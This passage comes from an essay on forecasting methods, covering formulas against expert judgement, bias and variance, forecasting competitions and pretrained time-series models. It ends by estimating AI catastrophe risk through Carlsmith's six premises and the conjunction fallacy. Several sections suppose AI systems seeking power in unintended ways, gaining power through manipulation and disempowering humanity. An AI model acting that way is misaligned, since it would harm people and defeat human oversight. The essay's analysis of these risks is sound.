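Both methods rank plant A as the most dangerous, but they disagree about B and C, which are close together under the best weights. Over many plants, the best weights give a correlation with accident costs of √(0.5² + 0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.71. Equal weights give (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3)/√3 = 0.69. Even an agency that got the order of importance backwards, with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, would achieve 0.65. Statisticians call this a flat maximum, because accuracy hardly changes near the best weights. Getting a direction wrong reduces accuracy much more. If the agency used equal weights but thought that untrained staff made a plant safer, the correlation would fall to (0.5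 + 0.4 − 0.3)/√3 = 0.35.

The same example shows why experts predict less accurately than a model of their own judgements. Suppose an inspector uses the best weights on average but applies them inconsistently, stressing leaks at one plant and training at another for no good reason. If this inconsistency adds as much variation to the ratings as the real differences between plants do, the inspector's correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.50. A linear model fitted to many of the inspector's ratings recovers the average weights without the inconsistency, so its correlation is again 0.71.

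Dawes reports that models of psychologists' judgements outperformed 26 of 29 psychologists in one study of psychiatric diagnosis. He knew of one published exception, in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and the models of them 72%. When another researcher rescaled the financial ratios, most of the models beat their officers. The simplest rule, which used only the ratio of assets to liabilities, did best and classified 80% of the firms correctly.

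Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, which suggests that the judges' own weights added little compared with their knowledge of which predictors to use and whether each should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, recorded several features of each biopsy, and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula using the recorded features did predict survival.

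### The broken-leg problem

A formula can use only the facts that its designer thought to include. Meehl gave the example of a formula that uses a professor's habits and circumstances to put the chance that he will go to the cinema on Friday night at 84%. A researcher who learns that the professor has just broken his thigh and is in a hip cast should ignore the formula. Each such fact is rare, but there are many of them, so together they could affect a sizeable share of cases.

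Experts often defend their judgement by saying they can tell when to depart from a formula. Grove and Meehl answer with arithmetic. Suppose an expert and a formula each make yes-or-no predictions about 100 cases and disagree on 20 of them. On the other 80 they are right or wrong together, say right on 58. If the expert is right on 8 of the 20 disagreements, the formula is right on the other 12, so the expert gets 66 cases right and the formula gets 70. An expert who was right on more than half of the disagreements would have scored higher than the formula. Because experts seldom outscore formulas, Grove and Meehl conclude that experts' departures from them tend to be mistakes.

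This claim is slightly stronger than their tally supports, since in a tie the experts' departures from the formula must have been right about half the time. Experts also depart from a formula simply because they weigh the same facts unevenly. Grove and Meehl accept that such lapses could hide a smaller number of good overrides, and they knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of departure. Kuncel and colleagues are less hopeful, reporting that experts' judgements usually contain little or no useful information beyond what a linear formula captures.

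The hip cast justifies overriding the formula because anyone can see it and everyone knows it will keep the professor at home. In most real cases, the expert is unsure of the special fact, its effect, or both. Grove and Meehl therefore recommend overriding a formula only on very clear evidence. Meehl also proposed testing experts who insist that a case is different by recording each time they say so and later counting how often they were right.

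### Recht's derivation

Recht argues that formulas beat expert judgement almost by definition once people agree to judge forecasts by their average score. He considers N people, each with recorded data x and an outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. A forecaster uses only x to assign each person a probability p. A scoring rule S(p, y), chosen in advance, gives each forecast a penalty, and the forecaster wants the lowest average penalty.

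Two people with identical data must receive the same forecast, because the forecaster has nothing else to go on. We can therefore sort people into groups with the same data. If a group has n members and the event happens to a fraction q of them, everyone in it receives the same p, and the group's average penalty is

q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0).

The overall average is the sum of these group averages, each multiplied by the group's share of the population, n/N. The forecast for one group has no effect on the penalty for another, so the forecaster can minimise each separately. For this purpose, q is the only fact about a group's outcomes that matters.

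With the Brier score, the best p is q, the rate at which the event happens in that group, for the same reason that forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. Nobody knows q in advance, but if new cases resemble old ones, the rate among past cases with the same data is a good estimate of it.

If 30 of 100 parolees with identical records will reoffend, a forecast of 30% for everyone has a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. An expert who forecasts 10% for half of them and 50% for the other half, but cannot tell which parolees are riskier, scores 0.25. If the expert can tell, so that 10% of the first half and 50% of the second reoffend, the score improves to 0.17.

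The expert's better score is consistent with the derivation, because the expert must have noticed something missing from the records. Meehl's answer was that someone should write it down. The formula would then have two groups instead of one and would also score 0.17. The evidence that experts rarely notice anything useful outside the records comes from the many studies in which they had extra information and still did no better, because this cannot be shown mathematically.

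Changing the penalties does not help the expert either. If an agency penalised a missed danger a hundred times more heavily than a false alarm, the best response for each group would change, but it would still depend only on the penalties and q.

Recht stresses that the argument requires a question with a small set of possible outcomes, and relevant facts that someone has recorded in a form a formula can use. Meehl himself thought expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. Recht notes that the second condition has become easier to meet, since language models can now process whole medical records.

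Each group must also contain enough past cases. Grove and Meehl point out that ten yes-or-no facts divide people into 1,024 groups. Burgess's 21 facts would have divided his sample of 3,000 into more than two million groups, almost all of them empty, so he could not have looked up the past rate for people exactly like the one he was assessing. He instead added up the favourable facts, which reduced the groups to 22 possible scores, and simple formulas are often used this way to get enough cases in each group.

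Finally, formulas depend on the future resembling the past. Recht observes that they become less accurate as populations change, and that doctors may keep using a risk assessment for decades although it loses its value within a few years. Kuncel and colleagues argue, however, that in hiring, the skills jobs require have been stable, and that linear formulas still work when the right weights change, as long as no predictor reverses direction. Recht also considers cases whose outcomes are completely unlike past experience, where neither an expert nor a formula can do well.

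### Applying the results to unprecedented risks

These studies compared ways of combining data, so they cannot show whether a two-premise argument beats a causal model with fifty steps. Unaided judgement did worse than formulas, however short or long the reasoning behind it. The formulas in Grove and Meehl's collection ranged from a cut-off on a single measurement to pattern-recognition software.

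Meehl's distinction is independent of the one between simple and elaborate methods. Once engineers have put probabilities into a fault tree, a computer can work out the answer by fixed steps. Carlsmith's six-premise chain is also mechanical, because he multiplied the probabilities instead of judging the total directly. The sceptics' observation that the world usually changes slowly is a simple argument, but getting from it to a 0.12% chance of catastrophe takes judgement. Meehl's evidence gives some reason to prefer the mechanical step in Carlsmith's forecast, but no reason to trust the six numbers he multiplied, because they were his own judgements and nobody can compare them with past frequencies.

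The larger obstacle is the lack of repeated cases. Burgess could estimate the risk for a score of 16 because he knew what became of a group of men with scores that high. Forecasters have no comparable record of civilisations that built AI systems more capable than themselves. They can avoid fitting weights by using equal ones, but they still need to know whether each predictor raises or lowers the risk, and for some AI predictors this is disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to increase the danger, whereas supporters of restrictions expect them to reduce it. In the chemical plant example, getting the direction of one predictor wrong halved the correlation.

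Grove and Meehl reject the claim that statistics cannot apply to a single event. They imagine a prisoner who is forced to play Russian roulette once and can choose between a revolver with one bullet and another with five. The prisoner would be foolish to say that the odds do not matter. Grove and Meehl are right that a single event can have a probability worth acting on, but the prisoner knows how many chambers each revolver has and how many are loaded, and no one has comparable knowledge about advanced AI.

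People who think AI far more dangerous than earlier technologies are in effect making a broken-leg argument. They claim that an AI more intelligent than humans would be so unlike electricity or the car that the record of those technologies does not apply. By Grove and Meehl's standard this is a weak case for an override, because the arrival of such an AI and its effects are both uncertain. But their standard assumes that the expert is overriding a formula with a proven record on similar cases. A base rate for "technologies" has no such record as a guide to AI, so a forecaster who departs from it gives up much less than a psychiatrist who ignores a tested scale.

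The most useful lesson for unprecedented risks is to list the considerations and score each one separately before forming an overall view. Dawes gives an example in which nobody had outcome data. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to adopt a new type of bullet, and civil liberties groups objected. Both sides argued about each bullet as a whole and hired ballistics experts to support their positions. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers what mattered to them, and they named the power to stop an attacker, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on each point, and the researchers weighted the three equally because the policymakers could not agree on weights. The city council adopted the bullet with the best overall score, which had more stopping power than the one in use and was less likely to cause injury.

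A government comparing two ways of releasing an AI model could proceed in the same way. It would ask security specialists to rate the risk of theft, biologists the risk of help with weapons, and engineers the risk of loss of control, and then add up the ratings. This would at least remove the inconsistency that lowered the inspector's accuracy. When two people disagree about the total, it would also show whether they disagree about the facts or about what matters.

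One danger is counting the same consideration twice. In Denver, the ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost identical, so equal weighting gave what was effectively one concern two-thirds of the total weight. Someone who gives equal weight to ten reasons to fear AI, six of which restate a single worry about control, makes the same mistake.

A total score also ranks options without giving a probability. Dawes accepted this because most of the decisions he considered were choices among options, such as students or types of bullet. A government choosing between two release plans may likewise need only a ranking. But if it wants to know whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%, it needs past outcomes to convert the score into a probability, and there are none for an AI catastrophe.

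Parts of a long forecast may still meet Recht's conditions. Companies have often had to decide whether to delay a product because of a known defect, so a forecaster could collect those cases and use the rate at which companies went ahead with the launch as an estimate for AI developers. A forecaster who thinks AI developers will behave differently can apply Meehl's test by writing down the reason and the adjusted estimate, then checking after a few dozen product launches whether the adjustment improved the estimate.

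## Deciding how much detail a forecasting model should have

Once forecasters have a starting probability and a way to combine evidence, they must decide how many factors to include. A model that leaves out an important factor will give wrong answers, but each factor they add means another number to estimate from limited data or guess. When forecasts are scored by squared error, statisticians can show exactly how these two sources of error trade off.

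### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose the outcome is y = f + e, where f is the best possible forecast and e is random noise that averages zero. A forecaster applies some method to past data and arrives at a forecast g. Slightly different data from the same source would have led the same method to a different g. Let m be the average of g over all the data sets that might have turned up. The error then has three parts:

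y − g = (f − m) + (m − g) + e.

To get the expected squared error, we square both sides and take the average. The products of different parts average zero, because m − g and e each average zero and the noise in a new outcome is independent of the past data. This leaves

expected squared error = (f − m)² + average of (m − g)² + average of e²,

or squared bias plus variance plus noise. Bias is how far the method misses on average. Variance is how much its forecasts change with the accidents of the data. Nobody can remove the noise. Extra detail usually lowers the bias and raises the variance, and a model overfits when the variance rises by more than the squared bias falls.

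Suppose a safety agency wants to forecast the yearly cost of accidents at individual chemical plants. The true average is $8 million for plants of an old design and $12 million for plants of a new design. Costs vary around both averages with a standard deviation of $6 million, so the noise term is 6² = 36. The agency has one year's records from n plants of each design.

A crude model ignores design and forecasts the average of all 2n plants for every plant. Its forecasts are biased by $2 million, but their variance is only 36/(2n) because the model uses all the records. A more realistic model takes a separate average for each design. Its forecasts have no bias, but their variance is 36/n.

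| Plants of each design | Error with one average (bias² + variance + noise) | Error with separate averages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 + 9 + 36 = 49 | 0 + 18 + 36 = 54 |
| 6 | 4 + 3 + 36 = 43 | 0 + 6 + 36 = 42 |
| 18 | 4 + 1 + 36 = 41 | 0 + 2 + 36 = 38 |

With two plants of each design, the agency forecasts better with the crude model, even though it knows that model is false, but with five or more, the truer model does better. More data reduces the variance of both models but not the crude model's bias, so the crude model's error cannot fall below 40.

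Finer distinctions increase the variance of a model's estimates because each estimate rests on fewer cases. If the agency has 36 plants, a single average has a variance of 1. If it sorts the plants into twelve kinds, with three plants of each, the variance of each average is 12. Those distinctions are worth making only if they remove more than 11 points of squared bias. Equal weights beat fitted ones in Dawes's studies of students' grades for the same reason.

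Variance comes only from numbers that the forecaster estimates from scarce data. If chemists have already measured the temperature at which a substance explodes, the agency can add it to the model with almost no increase in variance. The formula also applies only if new cases come from the same source as the old ones. If a plant of a third design opens and its accidents cost $40 million a year, both models' forecasts will be far off, and further records from the first two designs will not correct them.

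### Green and Armstrong's review

The formula shows that either kind of model can be more accurate. Green and Armstrong found that the simple method was more accurate than the complex one, or about as accurate, in 81 of their 97 comparisons. In the 25 papers that gave figures, complex methods had 27% more error on average. The increase ranged from 24% to 28% across judgement, extrapolation, causal models and combinations of forecasts.

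They had spent more than two years asking colleagues for studies in which complexity improved accuracy, and had written to the researchers whose work they cited. Of the 27 they could reach, 21 replied. The researchers who wrote one paper on neural networks disputed this interpretation of their work.

The result depends heavily on what they counted as simple. They judged simplicity by whether users could understand the method, not by the number of variables. They counted averaging several forecasts as simple, although Brighton and Gigerenzer, in the same journal issue, classed it as complex. Decomposition, which means splitting a problem into parts and forecasting each one, also counted as simple. Carlsmith's six-premise argument about AI is a decomposition that any patient reader can follow, so it would count as simple by their definition, and the 27% is not evidence against it.

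Green and Armstrong call their own assessments "crude" because the studies they reviewed defined simplicity in different ways. Some of their comparisons also set a few good simple methods against the average of all the complex ones. In a 1982 competition, for example, the two simplest suitable methods had 34% less error than the average of 16 others. A forecaster who had picked the best of the 16 would have lost much less accuracy. In a similar competition in 2000, the gap was about 1%. Green and Armstrong suggest that by then fewer people were entering the complex methods that had failed before. If so, the measured advantage of simple methods depends partly on how many bad complex methods people tested.

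The review's own evidence includes a case where added detail improved forecasts. Adjusting monthly economic series for the time of year requires an extra number for each month, but in the 1982 competition it cut the average error from 23.0% to 17.7%. Seasonal patterns repeat, so a few years of data are enough to estimate these numbers. The review is weak evidence that a forecaster should include as few factors as possible, though it is good evidence that, up to 2015, methods too complicated for their users to follow rarely improved forecasts of sales, traffic and economic series.

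### The Makridakis competitions

The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis organised the 1982 and 2000 contests as part of a series labelled M1 to M5. The organisers hold back the latest part of each data series, and entrants try to forecast it. In the first three contests, simple methods did about as well as sophisticated ones. The most successful included exponential smoothing, a weighted average of past values that gives recent ones more weight. In M3, neural networks were 3.4% less accurate than a version of exponential smoothing that assumes trends will gradually level off.

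Hybrid methods took the top two places in the M4 forecasting competition, which used 100,000 time series. The winner combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, and the runner-up used machine learning to weight several standard statistical forecasts. But a simple median of the forecasts from four statistical methods was about as accurate as either.

M5, held in 2020, was the first M competition that pure machine learning clearly won. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports that 5,507 teams forecast four weeks of daily sales at ten Walmart stores. The winner's error was 22.4% lower than that of the best of the organisers' 24 benchmarks, which was exponential smoothing applied to each product in each store. The winner was a student in South Korea with little forecasting experience. For each series, he averaged six models, each made of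 many small decision trees.

The data suited elaborate models unusually well. Entrants could fit one model to all 30,490 combinations of product and store, which gave them up to 58 million daily figures, along with prices, promotions and holidays. With that much data, even a model with a great many parameters has a small variance. Averaging several models reduces the variance further, and most of the leading teams known to have combined models weighted them equally.

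The gains were also uneven. The top 50 teams beat the benchmark by about 40% on Walmart's total sales but by only about 3% on individual products, where chance matters more. Only 7.5% of teams beat the best benchmark, and fewer than half beat a forecast of no change. Another 257 teams had submitted a forecast that would have beaten the benchmark, but chose a different one as their final entry. Makridakis and colleagues think misleading scores on earlier data probably led them to do this.

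Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, treats the 7.5% as a rough estimate of anyone's chance of beating simple exponential smoothing. He calculated that the winner was more accurate than the benchmark on 58.5% of the series, and that the benchmark beat all five prizewinners on 19.3%. Walmart keeps its prices steady, which makes its sales easier to forecast with simple methods. Kolassa expects elaborate models to have a clearer advantage at shops that rely on promotions.

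He also doubts that the extra accuracy is always worth the effort. Suppose a shop has no bottles in stock and will sell three this week. A forecast of four is more accurate than a forecast of six, but if bottles come in packs of eight, the shop orders one pack either way. Likewise, a more detailed risk model is worth building only if it might change a government's decision.

Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues (2022), in *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners*, point out that every competition has had a different winner and argue that complex methods will not repeat their M5 success. Forecasters have since had another chance to test this prediction, with a new kind of complex method.

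### Pretrained time-series models

Pretrained time-series models are neural networks that developers train on huge collections of data series. Users can apply them to a new series without further fitting. Google's TimesFM-3, released in August 2026, has 330 million parameters and learned from more than a trillion data points. By number of parameters, the usual measure of simplicity, it is one of the most complex forecasting models ever built. But its users estimate none of those parameters from their own data, so a short history adds little variance. The forecasts may still be biased if the new series behaves unlike those in the training data.

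In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) tested TimesFM-3 on 7,200 artificial series generated from nine known processes, so the model could not have seen the series before. For six of the processes, one of the classical statistical methods was correct, at least for the average outcome, while none was correct for the other three. The researchers fixed their main tests in advance.

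A forecasting method can match the process that generated the data and still do badly if it has too little data. On two years of monthly figures from an exponential smoothing process, automatic exponential smoothing had 2.7 times the error of a naive rule that repeated last year's figures. This happened because the software had so few observations that it chose a version of the model without seasonality, not because it overfitted. The naive rule used the yearly cycle without having to estimate it. ARIMA, which forecasts from recent values and recent errors, also did badly with two years of seasonal data. With four years or more, it was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on series from a seasonal ARIMA process.

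TimesFM-3's main strength was its reliability over the next 12 steps. For every type and length of series, its average error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method, whereas every classical method had at least 2.2 times the best error for at least one combination of type and length. TimesFM-3 was not reliable at longer range. In one process, growth had levelled off before the forecast began, so the correct forecast was a flat line, but TimesFM-3 and two other pretrained models forecast a decline. Over 48 steps, TimesFM-3 had more than seven times the error of a forecast of no change.

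Ebrahim and colleagues also used 101 American economic series, with outcomes from January 2025 to June 2026, after the period covered by TimesFM-3's documented training data. ARIMA had the lowest average error. TimesFM-3's was about 12% higher, a difference small enough to be chance. TimesFM-3 clearly beat only the naive method.

Results on other data range from large gains to small losses.

- Soni, Guduguntla and Das (2026), in *The Complexity Router*, found that a pretrained model had 44% less error than a simple linear model on road traffic, which follows strong daily and weekly cycles. On daily series from M4, the pretrained model was more accurate for only 50.3% of them. On a small set of electrical transformer temperatures it lost.
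- Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, forecast one home's electricity use. A model with fewer than 50,000 parameters, trained only on that home, had about 5% less error than a version of TimesFM with 500 million, even after they had adjusted TimesFM to the same data. They did not include a naive baseline, so the test does not show whether either model was worth using.
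- Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LiveHouse-TS*, had models forecast ten live data streams before the outcomes existed. Most of the eight pretrained models ranked above ARIMA, exponential smoothing and the naive rule. But Chronos-2, which came first on three fixed benchmarks, ranked seventh of the eight for its probability forecasts.

The live test is the strongest evidence here that pretrained models have a general advantage, because none of them could have memorised the answers. But it covered only a short period, and many of the models made the same mistakes when conditions changed abruptly. When the flow of the Potomac River dropped suddenly, for example, all the models that Wen and colleagues highlighted reacted too slowly. If models learned from similar data, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

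The forecasting researcher Rob Hyndman is more cautious. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (2026), he argues that these models have changed how organisations produce forecasts, but that nobody has yet shown that they are generally more accurate. Developers often compare them with badly tuned statistical methods, and public benchmarks overlap with the training data. He cites a study of 22 models and 401 data sets in which only 6% of the data sets were absent from every model's training data.

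Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, measured how much data classical methods need to catch up with pretrained models. On 16 of their 30 data sets, the best pretrained model stayed ahead however much data the classical methods had. On the other 14, a classical method caught up after between 21 and 22,177 observations. Jerome and Simon then tried to predict each data set's category from features such as length and seasonality. Their machine-learning classifier was right 40% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the most common category. They conclude that outside a few clear cases, such as short seasonal series, forecasters have to run a trial to find out which method is better.

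### Causal models against trends and baselines

All of these methods extend patterns in past data. Elaborate models of technological risk usually describe causes instead, such as what makes developers release a system or what makes a safeguard fail. Causal models can also overfit. Green and Armstrong describe forecasts of television audiences for sport, based on 34 past broadcasts, in which a model with one causal variable had 37% less error than models with two or three.

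Elaborate models can also have large biases. Many energy researchers forecast the cost of solar power with models of the whole energy system, which link fuel prices, investment, demand and policy. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections from such models for 2010 to 2020. The average projected fall in solar costs was 2.6% a year, and none of the projected falls exceeded 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over a decade, costs would drop by about a quarter at the average projected rate and by about four-fifths at the actual rate.

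Way and colleagues attribute such errors partly to assumptions built into the models, including minimum prices for solar power and limits on how fast it could spread. Their own forecasts relied instead on trends such as Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Earlier tests of these trends on past data for about 50 technologies had also shown how far off such forecasts tend to be.

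The solar case shows that a detailed model can be worse than a trend line when its details are untested guesses that all push the forecast in the same direction. But solar power is an especially favourable case for trend lines, because its costs had been falling for decades. A trend in costs also can't show whether an electricity grid would cope with a windless week in winter, or what a new tax would do. Answering those questions requires a model of the causes, even if the cost forecast comes from a trend line.

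More data about each case does not always help either. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict how American children and their families would be faring when the children were 15. They had nearly 13,000 variables on about 4,200 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine, and could use any method. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best models explained about 20% of the variation in school grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes, such as eviction. A simple model with four variables did almost as well.

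Most of the error probably arose because much of what happens to a family by the time a child is 15 depends on later events or on facts that no survey recorded. In the formula, this error counts as noise for anyone who had only these data. Overfitting is a less likely explanation. It was an obvious danger with about three variables for every family, but the teams knew this and many used methods designed to limit it.

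Epidemics are a better test of causal modelling because we understand the basic mechanism, in which infected people infect others until too few remain susceptible. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) assessed 27 models between April 2020 and October 2021. About two-thirds of them were more accurate than a baseline forecast that weekly deaths would stay at their latest level, with a margin of error based on past changes. A combination of all the eligible models was the most consistently accurate. Errors 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as errors one week ahead.

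So a third of the groups would have done better to forecast no change, even though they were describing a familiar process and received new data every week. Knowing how a virus spreads was not enough, because the number of deaths also depended on how people behaved, what governments ordered and which variants emerged. An alarming forecast may also prevent the deaths it predicts by persuading people to stay at home. Similarly, a forecast of an AI catastrophe could prevent one by persuading people to take precautions.

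### Why physics won in weather forecasting

Weather forecasting is the best example of a very detailed causal model beating simple rules, but the first attempt at such a model failed badly. In 1922 the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson published a forecast that he had calculated by hand from the laws of physics. It predicted that air pressure would rise by 145 hectopascals in six hours, more than the difference between a severe storm and a fine day. The real pressure had hardly changed. The physics was sound, but small errors in the starting measurements had produced large waves in his calculation that do not occur in the atmosphere.

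The first realistic computer forecasts, in 1950, came from a much simpler model. Jule Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft and John von Neumann treated the atmosphere as a single layer and used an equation that left out the fast waves. Meteorologists then restored the detail over several decades, as computers and measurements improved. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) report in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* that forecasts three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast became about as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years before.

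Three advantages made this possible. The laws of motion and heat were already well tested, so meteorologists did not have to estimate them from past weather. Satellites, balloons and ground stations measured the starting conditions worldwide. And forecasters found out within days whether they were right, thousands of times a year, so they could tell which additions helped. Even so, small measurement errors grow so fast that beyond about two weeks, a detailed forecast for a particular day is little better than the seasonal average.

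Neural networks have since overtaken physics-based models on many measures. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, report that Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. Like the winner of M5, GraphCast is a complex model with abundant data. But its success depended on earlier physics-based work, because researchers had used a physics-based model to help reconstruct the roughly four decades of global weather records it learned from.

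### Which conditions an unprecedented risk meets

More detailed models forecast better when the extra numbers came from tested laws or plentiful data and frequent feedback exposed mistakes. Simple methods did better when there was little data, when the added causes were guesses, or when the quantity being forecast changed slowly. The table compares an AI catastrophe with three of the cases above.

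| | Weather | Walmart's sales | Covid-19 deaths | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested laws | Yes | No | For the spread of infection, but not for behaviour | No |
| Past outcomes to learn from | Decades of global records | Up to 58 million daily figures | A few waves | None |
| Time until forecasters see the result | Days | Four weeks | Weeks | Decades, or never |

An unprecedented risk meets none of the conditions that favour a detailed model. Data on it are scarce, which favours a simple model, but the simple methods that won these contests had a long record of the quantity they were forecasting. Exponential smoothing needs data on past sales, and Wright's law needs data on past costs. For a harm that has never occurred, forecasting "no change" means forecasting that it never will. The success of simple methods in business forecasting therefore gives only modest support to a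 simple argument about catastrophe, whether reassuring or alarming.

Parts of the problem may still meet the conditions. Engineers have failure rates for backup generators, and economists have decades of data on the price of computing. A forecaster can include such numbers without adding much variance because the evidence for them comes from outside the forecast. A number for how a government would respond to a rogue AI system has no such support. But a model that leaves out the response in effect assumes that it would make no difference. A single rough allowance for it is usually better than ten guessed numbers about ministries, treaties and emergency powers. The same test applies to forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, some of which extend one trend while others simulate the whole research process.

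Forecasters can measure variance without waiting for an outcome. Several people could independently estimate the risk directly, then independently fill in the same detailed model. If their answers differ more with the model than without it, the detail has added variance. If they differ less, the model has made the group more consistent, though it may also have given everyone the same bias. The energy modellers broadly agreed that solar power would become cheaper slowly, and they found out they were wrong only because they could check their forecasts against actual prices.

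## Breaking a catastrophe into steps and multiplying the probabilities

Forecasters with no past catastrophes to count can still describe how one would happen, estimate the probability of each step and multiply. The arithmetic behind this is sound. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B),

and the same rule holds for longer chains. But it gives the right answer only if the estimates are right, and it covers only the catastrophes that go through all the listed steps. Carlsmith's six-premise argument of April 2021 is a useful example because he published every number and his doubts about each.

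### The six premises

Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far | A reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people can affordably build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% | AI progress may be too slow |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Collections of specialised systems may do the same work |
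| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | Training may remove most power-seeking, and testing may expose the rest |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Smaller incidents may prompt people to act first |
| 5. This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | People may contain the damage |
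| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | AI systems may create a good future anyway |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit all six premises. He called the estimate unstable. His own best guess moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and when he entered low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Differences at each step compound when the probabilities are multiplied, so six steps at 46% each give about 1%, while six at 86% each give about 40%.

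Faster AI progress alone could not have justified his later increase to above 10%. Even if the first two premises were certain, his other four probabilities would multiply to only 9.9%. To get well above 10%, he had to become more pessimistic about a later premise or assign more probability to catastrophes outside the chain.

### Why detailed stories seem likely

Many people judge a catastrophe as a whole story, without multiplying the probabilities of its steps. In a 1983 article, Tversky and Kahneman described a test of 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group gave an average probability of 0.47% that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations.

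An invasion together with a breakdown in relations cannot be more likely than a breakdown in relations for any reason, because every case of the combination includes a breakdown. Judging a combination to be more likely than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy. An invasion gives relations a reason to break down, and people find it easier to judge how likely a breakdown would be after an invasion than how likely both are together. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people's answer to the easier question raises their answer to the harder one.

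Each detail added to a scenario such as *AI 2027*, which narrates a possible AI takeover, can therefore make it more convincing even as the exact story becomes less probable. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but "highly misleading" as the main way to estimate its probability. The same applies to reassuring stories. A story in which engineers notice a dangerous flaw, tell their managers and fix it in time is also a chain of plausible steps, and it leaves out small mishaps like those that delayed Kahneman's textbook.

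People are less likely to rate a combination of events as more probable than one of its parts if they estimate the parts separately. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. When students first had to estimate how many men were over 55, 31% made this mistake. When they also gave all their answers as numbers of men out of 100, 11% did. Carlsmith's method also avoids the mistake, because the product of his six probabilities cannot be higher than any one of them.

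### Listed causes and missing ones

Listing the different ways an event could happen also makes it seem more likely. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler found that people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", although the two mean the same thing. People might have taken the list as a hint from the researchers, so Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. People knew this digit was not a hint, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

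People tend to judge an event more likely when the ways it could happen are listed, and less likely when the alternatives to it are listed. A survey that asks about AI takeover "by hacking, persuasion, biological weapons or any other means" will therefore tend to get higher probability estimates than one that asks about takeover alone, while a survey that describes several ways humans might stay in control will tend to get lower ones.

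When Tetlock had specialists work through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan, the probabilities they then gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100%. The effect was strongest among open-minded experts, who usually forecast better, because they found more of the scenarios believable. Tetlock and his colleagues later trained people for a forecasting tournament, encouraging them to imagine more futures but also warning them about totals above 100%. Anyone who estimates the probabilities of several routes to an AI catastrophe can check for this error by also estimating the chance of no catastrophe and seeing whether the total exceeds 100%.

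People also fail to notice what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this in *Fault Trees* (2012, first published in 1978) with diagrams of the reasons a car might not start. The full diagram had seven branches, including faults in the ignition and fuel systems, vandalism and "all other problems". Some car mechanics saw a version with three branches missing. They should have moved all the missing cases to "all other problems", but they increased that category by only about half the right amount. People who were not mechanics did worse. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject made smaller errors of this kind but still did not fully correct for the missing branches.

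Carlsmith acknowledges that his six premises leave out some routes to catastrophe. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in premise 2. An AI system might also gain power quietly, through manipulation and economic pressure, without ever causing a trillion dollars of visible damage. If mechanics underestimate the unlisted causes of a fault they see every week, an allowance of one or two percentage points for unlisted AI catastrophes could easily be too small. But a list of dangers may also leave out ways of stopping them, which would lead a forecaster to overestimate the risk.

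### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that advanced AI could cause human extinction, thinks forecasters should not multiply long chains of probabilities at all. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and his main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each one, and so at most about a 2% chance of the nomination, which Trump won.

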